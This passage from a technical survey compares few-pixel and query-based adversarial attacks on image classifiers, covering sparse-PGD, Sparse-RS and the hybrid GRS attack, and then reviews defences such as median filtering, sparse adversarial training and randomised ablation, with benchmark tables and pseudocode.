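| A | Differential evolution, rerun | ImageNet, AlexNet | Scores | Untargeted | 1 pixel | 15.4% | 34,420, mean, all |
| A | Consensus-based | ImageNet, AlexNet | Scores | Untargeted | 1 pixel | 15.0% | 34,513, mean, all |
| A | Single candidate, large jumps | ImageNet, AlexNet | Scores | Untargeted | 1 pixel | 5.9% | 37,673, mean, all |
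| – | One-pixel attack, original | ImageNet, AlexNet | Scores | Untargeted | 1 pixel | 16.0% | 25,600, mean, successes |
| – | Every corner value | CIFAR-10, any | Label | Either | 1 pixel | depends on network | 8,192 at most |
| B | Differential evolution, torchattacks | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Scores | Untargeted | 25 pixels | 13% | 11,032, mean, all |
| B | Simulated annealing | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Scores | Untargeted | 25 pixels | 84% | 3,598, mean, all |
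| – | Local search | CIFAR-10, Network in Network | Scores | Untargeted | 750 pixels (33 used) | 97.5% | 3,000, estimate, successes |
| – | JSMA, estimated derivatives | MNIST, LeNet | Scores | Targeted | 112 pixels (32 used) | 97.1% with exact derivatives | 12,560, estimate, successes |
| C | CornerSearch | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores | Untargeted | 50 pixels | 72.0% (error rate) | 600,000, limit |
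| C | Sparse-RS | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores | Untargeted | 50 pixels | 95.8% (error rate) | 10,000, limit |
| D | BruSLeAttack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores | Untargeted | 50 pixels | 98.0% | 913, mean |
| D | GreedyPixel | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores and surrogate | Untargeted | no pixel limit | 99.9% | 980, mean |
| E | STROKE | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores | Untargeted | 2% of area, nominal | 98.4% | 796, mean, all |
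| E | IMPACT | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores | Untargeted | 2% of area | 95.8% | 839, mean, all |
| E | Patch-RS | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores | Untargeted | 2% of area | 92.4% | 1,557, mean, all |
| F | SparseEvo | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Untargeted | 0.1% of values | 21.5% | 5,000, limit |
| F | RLGPA | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Untargeted | 0.1% of values | 89.0% | 5,000, limit |
| G | SparseEvo | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Targeted | 0.5% of values | 29.0% | 20,000, limit |
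| G | RLGPA | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Targeted | 0.5% of values | 75.5% | 20,000, limit |
| H | NES | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 98.4% | 1,388, mean, successes |
| H | Consensus-based | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 98.5% | 417, mean, successes |
| H | Square Attack | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 99.7% | 197, mean, successes |
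| I | NES | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Untargeted | L-infinity limit | 77.8% | 1,735, mean, successes |
| I | Bandits with tiles | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Untargeted | L-infinity limit | 95.4% | 1,117, mean, successes |
| J | NES | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Targeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550, median |
| J | NES | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Label | Targeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million, median |
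| – | ZOO | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Untargeted | no fixed limit, small L2 | 88.9% | 384,000, limit |
| – | SimBA with cosine waves, rerun | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Scores | Untargeted | no fixed limit, small L2 | 86.9% | 2,982, mean, all |
| K | Boundary Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Untargeted | L2 of 10 | half the images | 4,555, median |
| K | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Untargeted | L2 of 10 | half the images | 1,752, median |
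| L | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Untargeted | L-infinity 8/255 | half the images | 3,591, median |
| L | RayS | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label | Untargeted | L-infinity 8/255 | half the images | 328, median |

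## Comparison with gradient-based attacks

Gradient-based few-pixel attacks have often been weaker than gradient-free ones, even though an attacker with white-box access can compute gradients as well as run any of the attacks in the table above. Until about 2024, the strongest published few-pixel attack was probably Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients.

### Terms of a fair test

Two attacks can only be compared on the same images, with the same pixel budget and similar amounts of computation. The last is harder to arrange. A query is one forward pass through the network. A gradient also needs a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the output to the image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so one gradient step takes as much computation as three queries. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*,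 count it as one. They gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries against 1,000 gradient steps, but counting it as two would have allowed 3,000.

A gradient-free attack can take longer to run than a gradient-based one even when it does less network computation. On one graphics card, 10,000 steps of the gradient attack sparse-PGD took 117 to 172 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while 10,000 queries of the official Sparse-RS code took 277 to 423 seconds. Sparse-RS does a third of the network computation, so it must spend most of its time on other parts of the code.

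Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and others search for any such change within a budget $k$. Testing both at a fixed $k$ favours the second kind.

### PGD0 and SparseFool

PGD0, which Croce and Hein introduced together with CornerSearch, adapts PGD to a pixel budget. The attacker takes a gradient step on the whole image and then projects the result back to at most $k$ changed pixels. If $x$ is the original image, $z$ the image after the step and $z^*$ the same image clipped to the valid range, each pixel gets the score

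$$\phi_i = \sum_{c} (z_{ic} - x_{ic})^2 - \sum_{c} (z_{ic} - z^*_{ic})^2,$$

where $c$ runs over the colour channels. The $k$ pixels with the highest scores keep their new colours, and all the others go back to the original. A pixel outside the set therefore has to earn its place in a single step, in competition with pixels that may have been moving for many steps. This probably explains why PGD0 often gets stuck with a poor set.

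SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. Croce and Hein point out that it measures size by L1, the sum of the absolute changes, rather than by the number of pixels changed. Changing one value by 1 gives the same L1 size as changing ten values by 0.1, so SparseFool tends to change few pixels, but its objective does not require this. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image but changed 16.1 pixels on average, compared with 2.75 for CornerSearch. On Restricted ImageNet, SparseFool changed a median of 101 pixels and CornerSearch 50, though SparseFool ran about 55 times as fast.

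### σ-zero: a smooth count of changes

The number of changed values has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves. Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation,

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 to an input value counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attacker minimises the margin, cut off at zero, plus the total count divided by the number of input values. The gradient mostly lowers the margin until the classifier mislabels the image. After that, the margin term is zero, so the gradient only shrinks the change.

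Each of the 1,000 steps goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest entry.
2. Take a step against it and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Reset every value that has changed by less than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold slightly if the image is misclassified, and lower it if not.

The attacker keeps the misclassified image with the fewest changed values. Without the threshold, the attack would leave tiny changes all over the image.

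### Sparse-PGD: separating positions from colours

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the change as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ holds a colour change for every pixel and $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each pixel that actually changes and a 0 for the rest. The colours are easy to optimise, since their only limit is the valid range, and the attacker updates them with ordinary PGD steps:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi\left(p + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p L)\right)$$

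The mask is harder because it contains only zeros and ones. The attacker therefore keeps a continuous score $\tilde{m}_i$ for each pixel, improves the scores by gradient ascent and gives the $k$ highest a 1:

$$\tilde{m} \leftarrow \tilde{m} + \beta\,\frac{\nabla_{\tilde{m}} L}{\|\nabla_{\tilde{m}} L\|_2}, \qquad m = \text{top-}k(\tilde{m})$$

With a budget of two pixels and scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the mask contains the first two pixels. If the next step raises the third score to 0.8, that pixel replaces the second. Unlike in PGD0, a pixel outside the mask can build up its score over many steps. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack hasn't succeeded, the attacker draws new random scores.

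The projected version updates only the colours of pixels in the mask. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by a positive weight that depends on $\tilde{m}$, so it updates the colour of every pixel. Because the colour step uses only the gradient's sign, the weight has no effect, and every pixel's colour moves by the same amount. A pixel that enters the mask later therefore already has a colour set by earlier gradient steps. Neither version is better on all networks.

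### Sparse-RS's lead in 2022

In the 2022 conference version of *Sparse-RS*, Croce and colleagues reported that their attack beat every white-box few-pixel attack they tried. With 50 pixels, its error rates were 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50, compared with 87.0% and 81.2% for PGD0 and 42.6% and 39.6% for a version of JSMA that used the gradient of the cross-entropy. With a budget of 50 channel values, the best gradient attack came within 3.2 points of Sparse-RS on VGG-16 and 1.6 points on ResNet-50.

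The JSMA version did better with gradients estimated from queries (49.6% and 44.8%) than with exact ones, which suggests that the gradient attacks were using their gradients badly. The noise in the estimates may have led the JSMA version to try a wider range of pixels. PGD0 got much worse with estimated gradients, falling to 61.4% and 51.8%.

Both 2024 attacks have beaten Sparse-RS on some networks. Cinà and colleagues compared the three attacks, allowing each to change up to 100 channel values. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, the better version of sparse-PGD on 95.4% and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. On a robust transformer, the rates were 78.8%, 66.3% and 45.9%. Sparse-RS beat σ-zero in only one of their published comparisons, on an MNIST network with a limit of 24 values (98.9% against 98.1%). But 2,000 queries is a tight limit for Sparse-RS, which Zhong and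 Liu found was still improving after 10,000.

Zhong and Liu gave the attacks up to 10,000 iterations and tuned the settings of Sparse-RS, which made it stronger than the original. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Apart from the first, the networks learned from attacked images during training:

| Network | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS |
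|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 54.5% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 55.0% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Trained against L1 attacks | 65.4% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| Trained against PGD0 | 62.8% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Trained against sparse-PGD | 88.3% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% |

Sparse-PGD is the strongest gradient attack in every row. It also beats Sparse-RS on the networks trained against L2 and L1 attacks. The results in the last two rows look quite different.

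### Gradient masking and mixed ensembles

The network trained against PGD0 withstands 20-pixel PGD0 attacks on 56.0% of images, but Sparse-RS shows that it withstands all 20-pixel attacks on at most 2.9%. It had learned to make PGD0 fail without becoming robust. This is gradient masking, the same kind of problem that made defensive distillation look effective against JSMA. A gradient-free attack can expose gradient masking because it uses only the scores the network returns.

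Zhong and Liu find that Sparse-RS often beats gradient attacks on sparse perturbations, and they also call this gradient masking. However, they suggest it happens because projecting to $k$ pixels often pushes the update far from the gradient's direction, which would be a weakness of the attack rather than a property of the network. A gradient attack may therefore lose to random search either because the gradients are misleading or because the attack uses good gradients poorly.

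For an evaluator, the remedy is the same in both cases. AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness to small changes across the whole image, consists of three gradient attacks and Square Attack, the random search over blocks. As Sheatsley and colleagues describe it, two of the gradient attacks are versions of PGD that need no tuning. One of these maximises the loss

$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{j \ne y} f_j}{f_{\pi_1} - f_{\pi_3}},$$

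where $f_{\pi_1}$ and $f_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, this ratio stays the same, so a very confident network can't hide its gradients that way. Square Attack is there for other kinds of masking.

Zhong and Liu built sparse-AutoAttack on the same principle for pixel budgets. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, then projected sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, each for 10,000 iterations, and stops attacking an image as soon as one succeeds. They left out AutoAttack's special loss and adaptive step sizes because these didn't help with pixel budgets. An image that survives all three attacks requires the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes sparse-AutoAttack as the most powerful sparse attack.

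### Where gradients help and where they mislead

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the members of sparse-AutoAttack in November 2026. The experiments covered 13 CIFAR-10 settings, with 1,000 or 2,000 images each, and five ImageNet networks with 1,000 images each. Every attack ran for 10,000 steps or queries.

On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS was stronger than both versions of sparse-PGD in eight settings and weaker in five. On ImageNet, which attack was stronger depended on the pixel budget. The table gives robust accuracies, using the better version of sparse-PGD in each case. The two robust ResNet-50 networks come from work whose first authors are Salman and Wong.

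| ImageNet network | Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | Sparse-RS, 20 pixels | Sparse-PGD, 50 | Sparse-RS, 50 | Sparse-PGD, 100 | Sparse-RS, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 20.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 14.4% | 12.7% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Salman) | 27.2% | 19.8% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Wong) | 21.4% | 17.9% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
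| Robust XCiT-S12 | 48.0% | 51.2% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |

Sparse-RS leads on four of the five networks with a budget of 20 pixels, on two with 50 and on none with 100. Zhong and Liu saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 and suggest that random search works best when a small budget limits the number of possible pixel sets. Sparse-PGD also had three times as much computation here, so Sparse-RS might have kept its lead at larger budgets if both had had the same amount.

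The gradient-based attack sparse-PGD had its clearest advantage over the gradient-free Sparse-RS on XCiT-S12, a transformer. When the attacks could change 50 pixels, sparse-PGD left 30.5% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 40.3%. Sparse-RS did better on a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse-PGD, which is the clearest result in its favor. With 20 pixels, it left 61.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 80.5% for sparse-PGD, and used a third of the computation.

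### Why a full pixel change breaks the linear approximation

A gradient predicts the effect of a change by assuming that the margin keeps falling or rising at its current rate. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $v$ the change in its colour, the predicted change in the margin is $\langle g_i, v \rangle$, the sum over the channels of gradient times change. The true rate may drift as the colour changes. Suppose that the gradient at this pixel changes by at most $\lambda_i$ per unit of distance. After a fraction $t$ of the way, it can have drifted by $\lambda_i t \|v\|$, and adding up the resulting errors gives

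$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v \rangle| \le \int_0^1 \lambda_i t \|v\|^2\,dt = \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

The last step holds because each of the $C$ channels can change by at most 1. For a colour pixel, the error can therefore be as large as $1.5\lambda_i$. Limiting each channel to a change of 4/255, as many dense attacks do, would make the predicted effect about 64 times smaller but the error bound about 4,000 times smaller. Gradients therefore predict the effect of small changes much more reliably.

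The bound guarantees that adding a pixel lowers the margin only if the predicted fall is larger than $\lambda_i C/2$. Nobody has estimated $\lambda_i$ for these networks, so the November 2026 experiments measured the reliability of the predictions directly. A search ran for up to 1,000 steps on each network. For 64 images that were still correctly classified, the experimenters then tried every possible single pixel, at the colour the gradient recommended, and compared the real change in the margin with the prediction. They did the same for removing each pixel already in the set. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no relation:

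| Networks | Size of effect, adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD (two networks) | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Standard ImageNet ResNet-50 | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| Four robust ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

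The pixels that the gradient ranks highest can be among the worst to change. On the robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020. The gradient was more useful for choosing colours. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the colour chosen using the gradient was the best of the eight corner values 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

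These correlations come from images that had already survived many steps, so they may understate how useful gradients are on easier ones. On XCiT-S12, a gradient-guided proposal was 4.3 times as likely as a Sparse-RS proposal to improve the margin before step 100, but only 1.6 times as likely before step 1,000. On the sparse-trained network where sparse-PGD left 80.5%, the ratios were 0.6 and 0.8, so gradient-guided proposals were worse than random ones even before step 100. The gradients on this network are misleading, so sparse-PGD's poor result isn't only due to how it handles them.

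### GRS: the gradient proposes, the loss decides

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the hybrid attack in the same study, keeps the structure of Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to make better proposals. It accepts a proposal only if the real margin falls, so a bad gradient can waste steps but never makes the image worse for the attacker.

For a pixel outside the current set, the gradient recommends raising each channel to 1 if that should lower the margin, and lowering it to 0 otherwise. If $d_{ic}$ is the distance that channel $c$ would move, the predicted fall is

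$$\Phi_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}|\,d_{ic}.$$

For a pixel with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and a margin gradient of (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), raising red by 0.8 should reduce the margin by 0.24, lowering green by 0.5 should reduce it by 0.05, and lowering blue by 0.9 should reduce it by 0.18. The recommended colour is therefore pure red, and its score is the sum of these reductions, 0.47. A pixel $j$ already in the set gets the score $\kappa_j = -\langle g_j, v_j \rangle$, which uses the gradient to estimate how much the pixel is contributing.

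```
input: image x, pixel budget k, step limit n
S      <- k random pixels with random colours
m, g   <- margin and gradient of the changed image
barred <- empty

for t = 1, ..., n, while m >= 0:
    q      <- number of pixels to swap (shrinks over the run)
    Phi    <- predicted gain of each pixel outside S
    kappa  <- estimated contribution of each pixel in S
    if either side has fewer than q unbarred pixels:
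        barred <- empty
    A      <- q unbarred pixels outside S, mild preference for high Phi
    B      <- q unbarred pixels in S, strong preference for low kappa
    barred <- barred plus A and B
    S'     <- S without B, plus A in their recommended colours
    m', g' <- margin and gradient of the image changed at S'
    if m' < m:
        S, m, g <- S', m', g'
        barred  <- empty

return x with the pixels in S changed
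```

While the margin is 0.5 or more, the attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy instead of the margin's.

The "preference" is a random draw in which each pixel's probability is proportional to $e^{z/T}$. Here $z$ is the pixel's score in standard deviations from the mean, with the sign set so that better choices are positive, and $T$ is a temperature. Adding pixels uses $T = 4$, which makes a pixel four standard deviations above the mean 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. Removing pixels uses $T = 1$, which makes it 55 times as likely. The temperature is lower for removal because, in the ImageNet measurements, the ranking of pixels to remove was much more reliable than the ranking of pixels to add. The barred list stops the attacker from repeatedly proposing the same few pixels while the gradient stays the same.

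### What GRS gained, and from what

These are the robust accuracies on the two networks that show the strengths and weaknesses of gradients most clearly:

| Attack | ImageNet XCiT-S12, 50 pixels | Sparse-trained CIFAR-10 network, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 30.5% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 40.3% | 61.4% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 28.4% | 61.3% |
| GRS | 26.4% | 58.0% |
| GRS without the barred list | 26.3% | 62.0% |
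| GRS, accepting every proposal | 43.7% | 87.2% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS combined | 23.4% | 56.3% |

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or at most one percentage point weaker, in 17 of the 18 main settings (13 on CIFAR-10 and the five ImageNet networks at 50 pixels). It was significantly stronger in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, a CIFAR-10 network where robust accuracy was 6.4% under GRS and 4.7% under sparse-AutoAttack. GRS uses 30,000 forward passes instead of up to 70,000, and on CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as sparse-AutoAttack's three component attacks run in full. Evaluators with enough compute should still run both, since each broke images that the other missed.

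In ablations that remove one part of the attack at a time, the acceptance rule looks by far the most important, although accepting every proposal hurts GRS more than it would hurt a different kind of attack. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, GRS left 3.3% of images correctly classified with its normal rule and 27.3% when it accepted every proposal. Projected sparse-PGD also accepts every step, and it left only 3.7%. Sparse-PGD adds up pixel scores over many steps, so it keeps a record of which pixels have looked useful. GRS keeps only its current set, so it depends on the acceptance rule to retain what it has found.

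In experiments with an earlier version of GRS on five CIFAR-10 settings, replacing the gradient's recommended colours with random corner values raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Choosing the pixels uniformly at random, rather than with the gradient, raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both uses of the gradient also strengthened the attack on the sparse-trained network, where the gradient's predictions were negatively correlated with the truth. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not explain this result.

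It is also unclear whether using the gradient justifies the extra computation on that network. GRS beat Sparse-RS there by 3.4 points with three times the computation. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered robust accuracy from 58.0% to 55.3%, so extra steps alone give nearly as large an improvement. The study doesn't test Sparse-RS with 30,000 queries, which would have been the natural comparison. On XCiT-S12, the gap of 13.9 points is probably too large for extra queries to close. GRS runs faster either way, at least compared with the official Sparse-RS code.

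GRS needs white-box access, so it can replace Sparse-RS in a robustness test but not in an attack on a remote service. The experimenters chose three of its settings after comparing nine variants on two ImageNet networks. That could have inflated the results, but the settings also improved GRS by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three networks. With 100 pixels on the standard ResNet-50, GRS was weaker than the ensemble, at 0.9% against 0.3%.

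### Were GreedyPixel, σ-zero and PGD0 tested fairly?

GRS also beat three other attacks by wide margins on CIFAR-10, but none of them ran under ideal conditions.

Wang and colleagues designed GreedyPixel mainly for changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 spread over many pixels. In the GRS comparison, it could change only the top $k$ pixels of its list, so part of the pixel budget went unused whenever it rejected one of them. With 50 pixels, a full pass takes only 400 of the 10,000 queries. Wang and colleagues had already found that a cap reduces the success rate. With small changes and full knowledge of a CIFAR-10 network, GreedyPixel succeeded on every image without a cap but on only 50.3% when limited to the top 10% of pixels. Their algorithm can also recompute the order during the attack, but the GRS comparison doesn't mention this option. GreedyPixel left 48% to 69% of images unbroken on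 the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, but this result is little evidence of how well it works with small changes spread over many pixels.

σ-zero had a different handicap. It minimises the number of changed channel values and saves nothing by putting three of them in the same pixel, but the test counted pixels. A solution with 25 changed values could fail a 20-pixel limit that allows 60. Even so, on ImageNet with 50 pixels it was stronger than Sparse-RS on four of the five networks and about level with GRS on two. On the robust CIFAR-10 networks it was much weaker, leaving 19% to 37%.

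The PGD0 result on ImageNet looks too weak. The attack left 48.2% of images correctly classified on the standard ResNet-50, whereas Croce and colleagues reported an error rate of 81.2% in 2022, which leaves only 18.8%. Sparse-RS gave similar results in the two studies, 5.3% and 4.2%, so different images or network weights probably don't explain the gap. The step size may explain it. The GRS study reports a single setting, in which the changes in one step add up to about 470. That averages 0.15 per value on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.003 on an ImageNet image, and a new pixel must change enough in one step to replace an old one.

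### Dense attacks

Gradient-based attacks have worked much better when every pixel may change a little. Croce and colleagues note that PGD estimates robustness accurately under L-infinity and L2 limits but not under limits on the number of changed pixels, which is consistent with the error bound.

On ordinary networks, Square Attack and PGD both succeed nearly 100% of the time, so success rates hardly distinguish them. Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images at a limit of 0.05 in Roith and colleagues' comparison. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an improved version of PGD reached 99.9% to 100% on three ImageNet networks at a limit of about 0.016.

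Robust networks are a harder test, and there Wang and colleagues' results allow a comparison between gradient attacks and GreedyPixel in its intended setting. They attacked three robust CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 4 levels and gave GreedyPixel 20,000 queries and a surrogate to order the pixels:

| Success rate | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-82-8 | XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved PGD | 16.0% | 13.1% | 20.7% |
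| AutoAttack | 16.7% | 14.2% | 21.8% |
| GreedyPixel | 16.4% | 14.0% | 21.3% |

With 1,000 images, these differences are at most 11 images per network. So on small images, an attacker with scores and enough queries can do about as well as one with the attacked network's gradients.

Attacks on ImageNet classifiers take much less computation when they can use the gradient. With 20,000 queries and the same limit on the change to each image, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of images for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 37.8% for a vision transformer, while the improved PGD succeeded on at least 99.9% for both. With up to 400,000 queries, GreedyPixel also reached 99.9% on the ResNet-50, but it took 47 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for PGD.

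## Defences against few-pixel and query-based attacks

A defender can clean the image before classifying it, train the network on attacked images, prove that no small set of pixel changes alters the label, or make queries less informative. Only a proof covers attacks not yet invented, and so far proofs work only when the attacker can change just a few pixels.

### Filtering and reconstruction

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the 3×3 square around it. If an attacker turns one grey pixel white, its square might contain 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47 and 1. The median is 0.44, so the filter replaces the white pixel with a grey one. The white pixel also lies in the squares of its eight neighbours, but it can shift each of their medians by only one place in the sorted order, which hardly changes their values in a smooth part of the image.

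The filter also erases real detail, such as lines one pixel wide, and a 32×32 image has little detail to begin with. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, note that practical defences against few-pixel attacks often leave accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 90%, while their unprotected ResNet-18 reached 93%. Replacing only the pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours erases less detail. Morshed and colleagues list this kind of selective recovery as a priority for future research.

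An attacker who takes the filter into account treats the filter and the network as one classifier. Score-based attacks do this automatically, because the scores they receive are computed from the filtered image. The filter removes isolated pixels, but an attacker can still use clusters, since five white pixels in a 3×3 square make its median white. The filter would erase a straight vertical line one pixel wide, keep most of a line two pixels wide, and remove only the four corner pixels from a 20×20 patch. It therefore forces the attacker to change more pixels but doesn't rule out an attack.

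Selective recovery depends on a threshold for what counts as an outlier. The large colour changes of the original one-pixel attack are easy to spot, but Su and colleagues' later five-pixel version changed channels by only 19 to 25 levels. With a threshold low enough to catch such changes, the defence would also replace pixels at many natural edges.

Other defences try to reconstruct the original image or compare the input with a model of each class. The MNIST classifiers ABS and Binary ABS use a generative model of each digit and choose the digit whose model best fits the image. Levine and Feizi list the median number of pixels the Pointwise attack had to change as 16.5 for ABS and 22 for Binary ABS, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Sparse-RS later fooled both classifiers on about half the images by changing 12 pixels, so much of their apparent robustness came from the weakness of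 the earlier attack.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels. When Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried this with local-search images in 2016, it helped by only one to two percentage points.

Local search needs roughly 3,000 queries per image, so attacking the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once takes about 150 million forward passes. Generating new attacks after every weight update during adversarial training would be impractical. A network that trains on old adversarial images can learn to handle the particular pixels changed in them, while changes to other pixels still fool it.

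Zhong and Liu reduced the computation needed to generate new attacks during training by running sparse-PGD for only 20 steps on each batch of images. Their sAT method trains on the attacked images, while sTRADES also uses the clean images and penalises changes in the network's probabilities under attack. In both methods, the training attack can change more pixels than the test attack, and it uses either the projected or the unprojected gradient, chosen at random for each batch. It draws new pixel scores after ten steps without a change in the set of pixels, instead of three, because frequent restarts would leave too few of the 20 steps to improve a set.

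These are results on the CIFAR-10 test set, with robust accuracy measured by sparse-AutoAttack:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks (four networks) | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| Against L2 attacks (four networks) | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| Against L1 attacks (two networks) | 76.2% and 80.7% | 16.8% and 16.9% |
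| Against PGD0 (two networks) | 77.5% and 90.0% | 2.4% and 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, sAT lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points and sTRADES lowers it by 4.1. sTRADES is also more robust, so there is little reason to choose sAT. Its robust accuracy of 61.7% is an upper limit on its true robustness, and the GRS attack from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has since lowered it to 58.0%.

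The training is slow because 20 attack steps and one weight update require about 21 forward and backward passes per batch instead of one. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reports that with a single attack step, robust accuracy falls from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

One network trained with one-step sAT correctly classified 77.5% of clean images, 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, and none of those altered by sparse-AutoAttack. Accuracy was probably higher on the one-step attack's images than on clean ones because the attack uses the true label and leaves traces of it in the image. Reducing the strength of the colour changes didn't make the network fail either, which suggests that the one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels rather than the wrong colours. Softer training labels and a loss like that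 of sTRADES make training more stable and narrow the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

### Whether robustness to dense changes carries over

Training against small changes to the whole image gives some protection on CIFAR-10, but not much. The limits used in training help explain the order in the table. The L-infinity limit of 8/255 keeps every pixel from changing noticeably. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows one channel of one pixel to move by half its range. The L1 limit of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, and the networks trained with it were the most robust of the three groups. Even so, sparse-AutoAttack succeeded against them on more than four fifths of all images.

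On MNIST, training a network against L-infinity attacks can make it more vulnerable to few-pixel attacks. In Levine and Feizi's comparison, the Pointwise attack needed a median of 4 pixels to fool a network trained this way and 9 to fool an ordinary one. Of the four robust ImageNet networks attacked with 20-pixel Sparse-RS in November 2026, only the transformer XCiT-S12 did better than the standard ResNet-50. A defender who expects few-pixel attacks should therefore test for them directly, even if the network scores well against dense attacks.

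### Randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi's defence gives a robustness guarantee by hiding most of the image. It keeps a random set of $s$ pixels, blanks out the others and classifies what remains. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the label with the most votes. Training also uses blanked images. The defence encodes each visible channel value $v$ as the pair $(v, 1-v)$ and each missing value as (0, 0), so the network can distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, whose channels are all (0, 1).

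If an attacker changes $k$ of the image's $d$ pixels, most of the random sets contain none of them, and those votes stay the same. The share of votes for any class can change by at most the probability that a set contains at least one altered pixel:

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-k}{s}}{\binom{d}{s}}$$

The label is safe if the winning class still has more than half the votes after losing $\Delta$.

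For an MNIST image with $d = 784$ and $s = 45$, if 9,300 of 10,000 votes are for "7", the true share is at least 92.6% with 95% confidence.

| Pixels changed | $\Delta$ | Share of votes needed | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% | yes |
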